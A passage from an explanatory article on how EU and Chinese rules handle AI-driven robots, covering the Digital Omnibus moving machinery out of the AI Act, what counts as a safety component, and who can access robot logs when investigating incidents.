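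However, these duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation created tangled requirements. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, removes the overlap by taking machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on logs and incident reports, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, the date is 2 December 2027. EUROGIP points out that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes.

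Much will also depend on which robots the new requirements cover. They apply to high-risk AI that is a safety component or is itself the regulated product. According to the European Union, software that only provides automation or convenience has no safety function. But the definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people. A policy that controls a box-carrying robot provides automation, but its failure could break somebody's arm, so manufacturers and regulators may well disagree about whether the requirements cover it.

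China has a registration scheme for humanoid robots, which can help establish which machine was involved in an incident and who made it. Press accounts of the kick in Shaoxing disagreed on this point. An investigator would still need the robot's logs to explain the movement.

### Who investigates and who sees the logs

The owner and the manufacturer usually investigate first, because they have the evidence. The owner has the robot, the remote and access to the witnesses. The manufacturer has the training data, the original software and the ability to decode the logs. If the planner runs in a data centre, a third company may have the planner's text. Any of them could be at fault and can withhold the evidence that would show it.

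European authorities can demand some of this evidence. Under the Machinery Regulation, long-term logs are kept so that a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance if a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation doesn't give injured workers, journalists or outside researchers access to these logs, so they would need a court, an authority or the company's consent. Under the AI Act, a provider must investigate a serious incident itself. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule would protect the evidence from a well-meant repair if the Commission extends it to machinery.

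Elsewhere, access has depended on the companies involved, as in the Cruise, Hugging Face and Xi'an cases. The box robot's owner could avoid this by leaving a sealed copy of the data with a neutral party before the manufacturer's engineers arrive. The two companies could also agree in advance which replays to run, and write down which results would count against each explanation.
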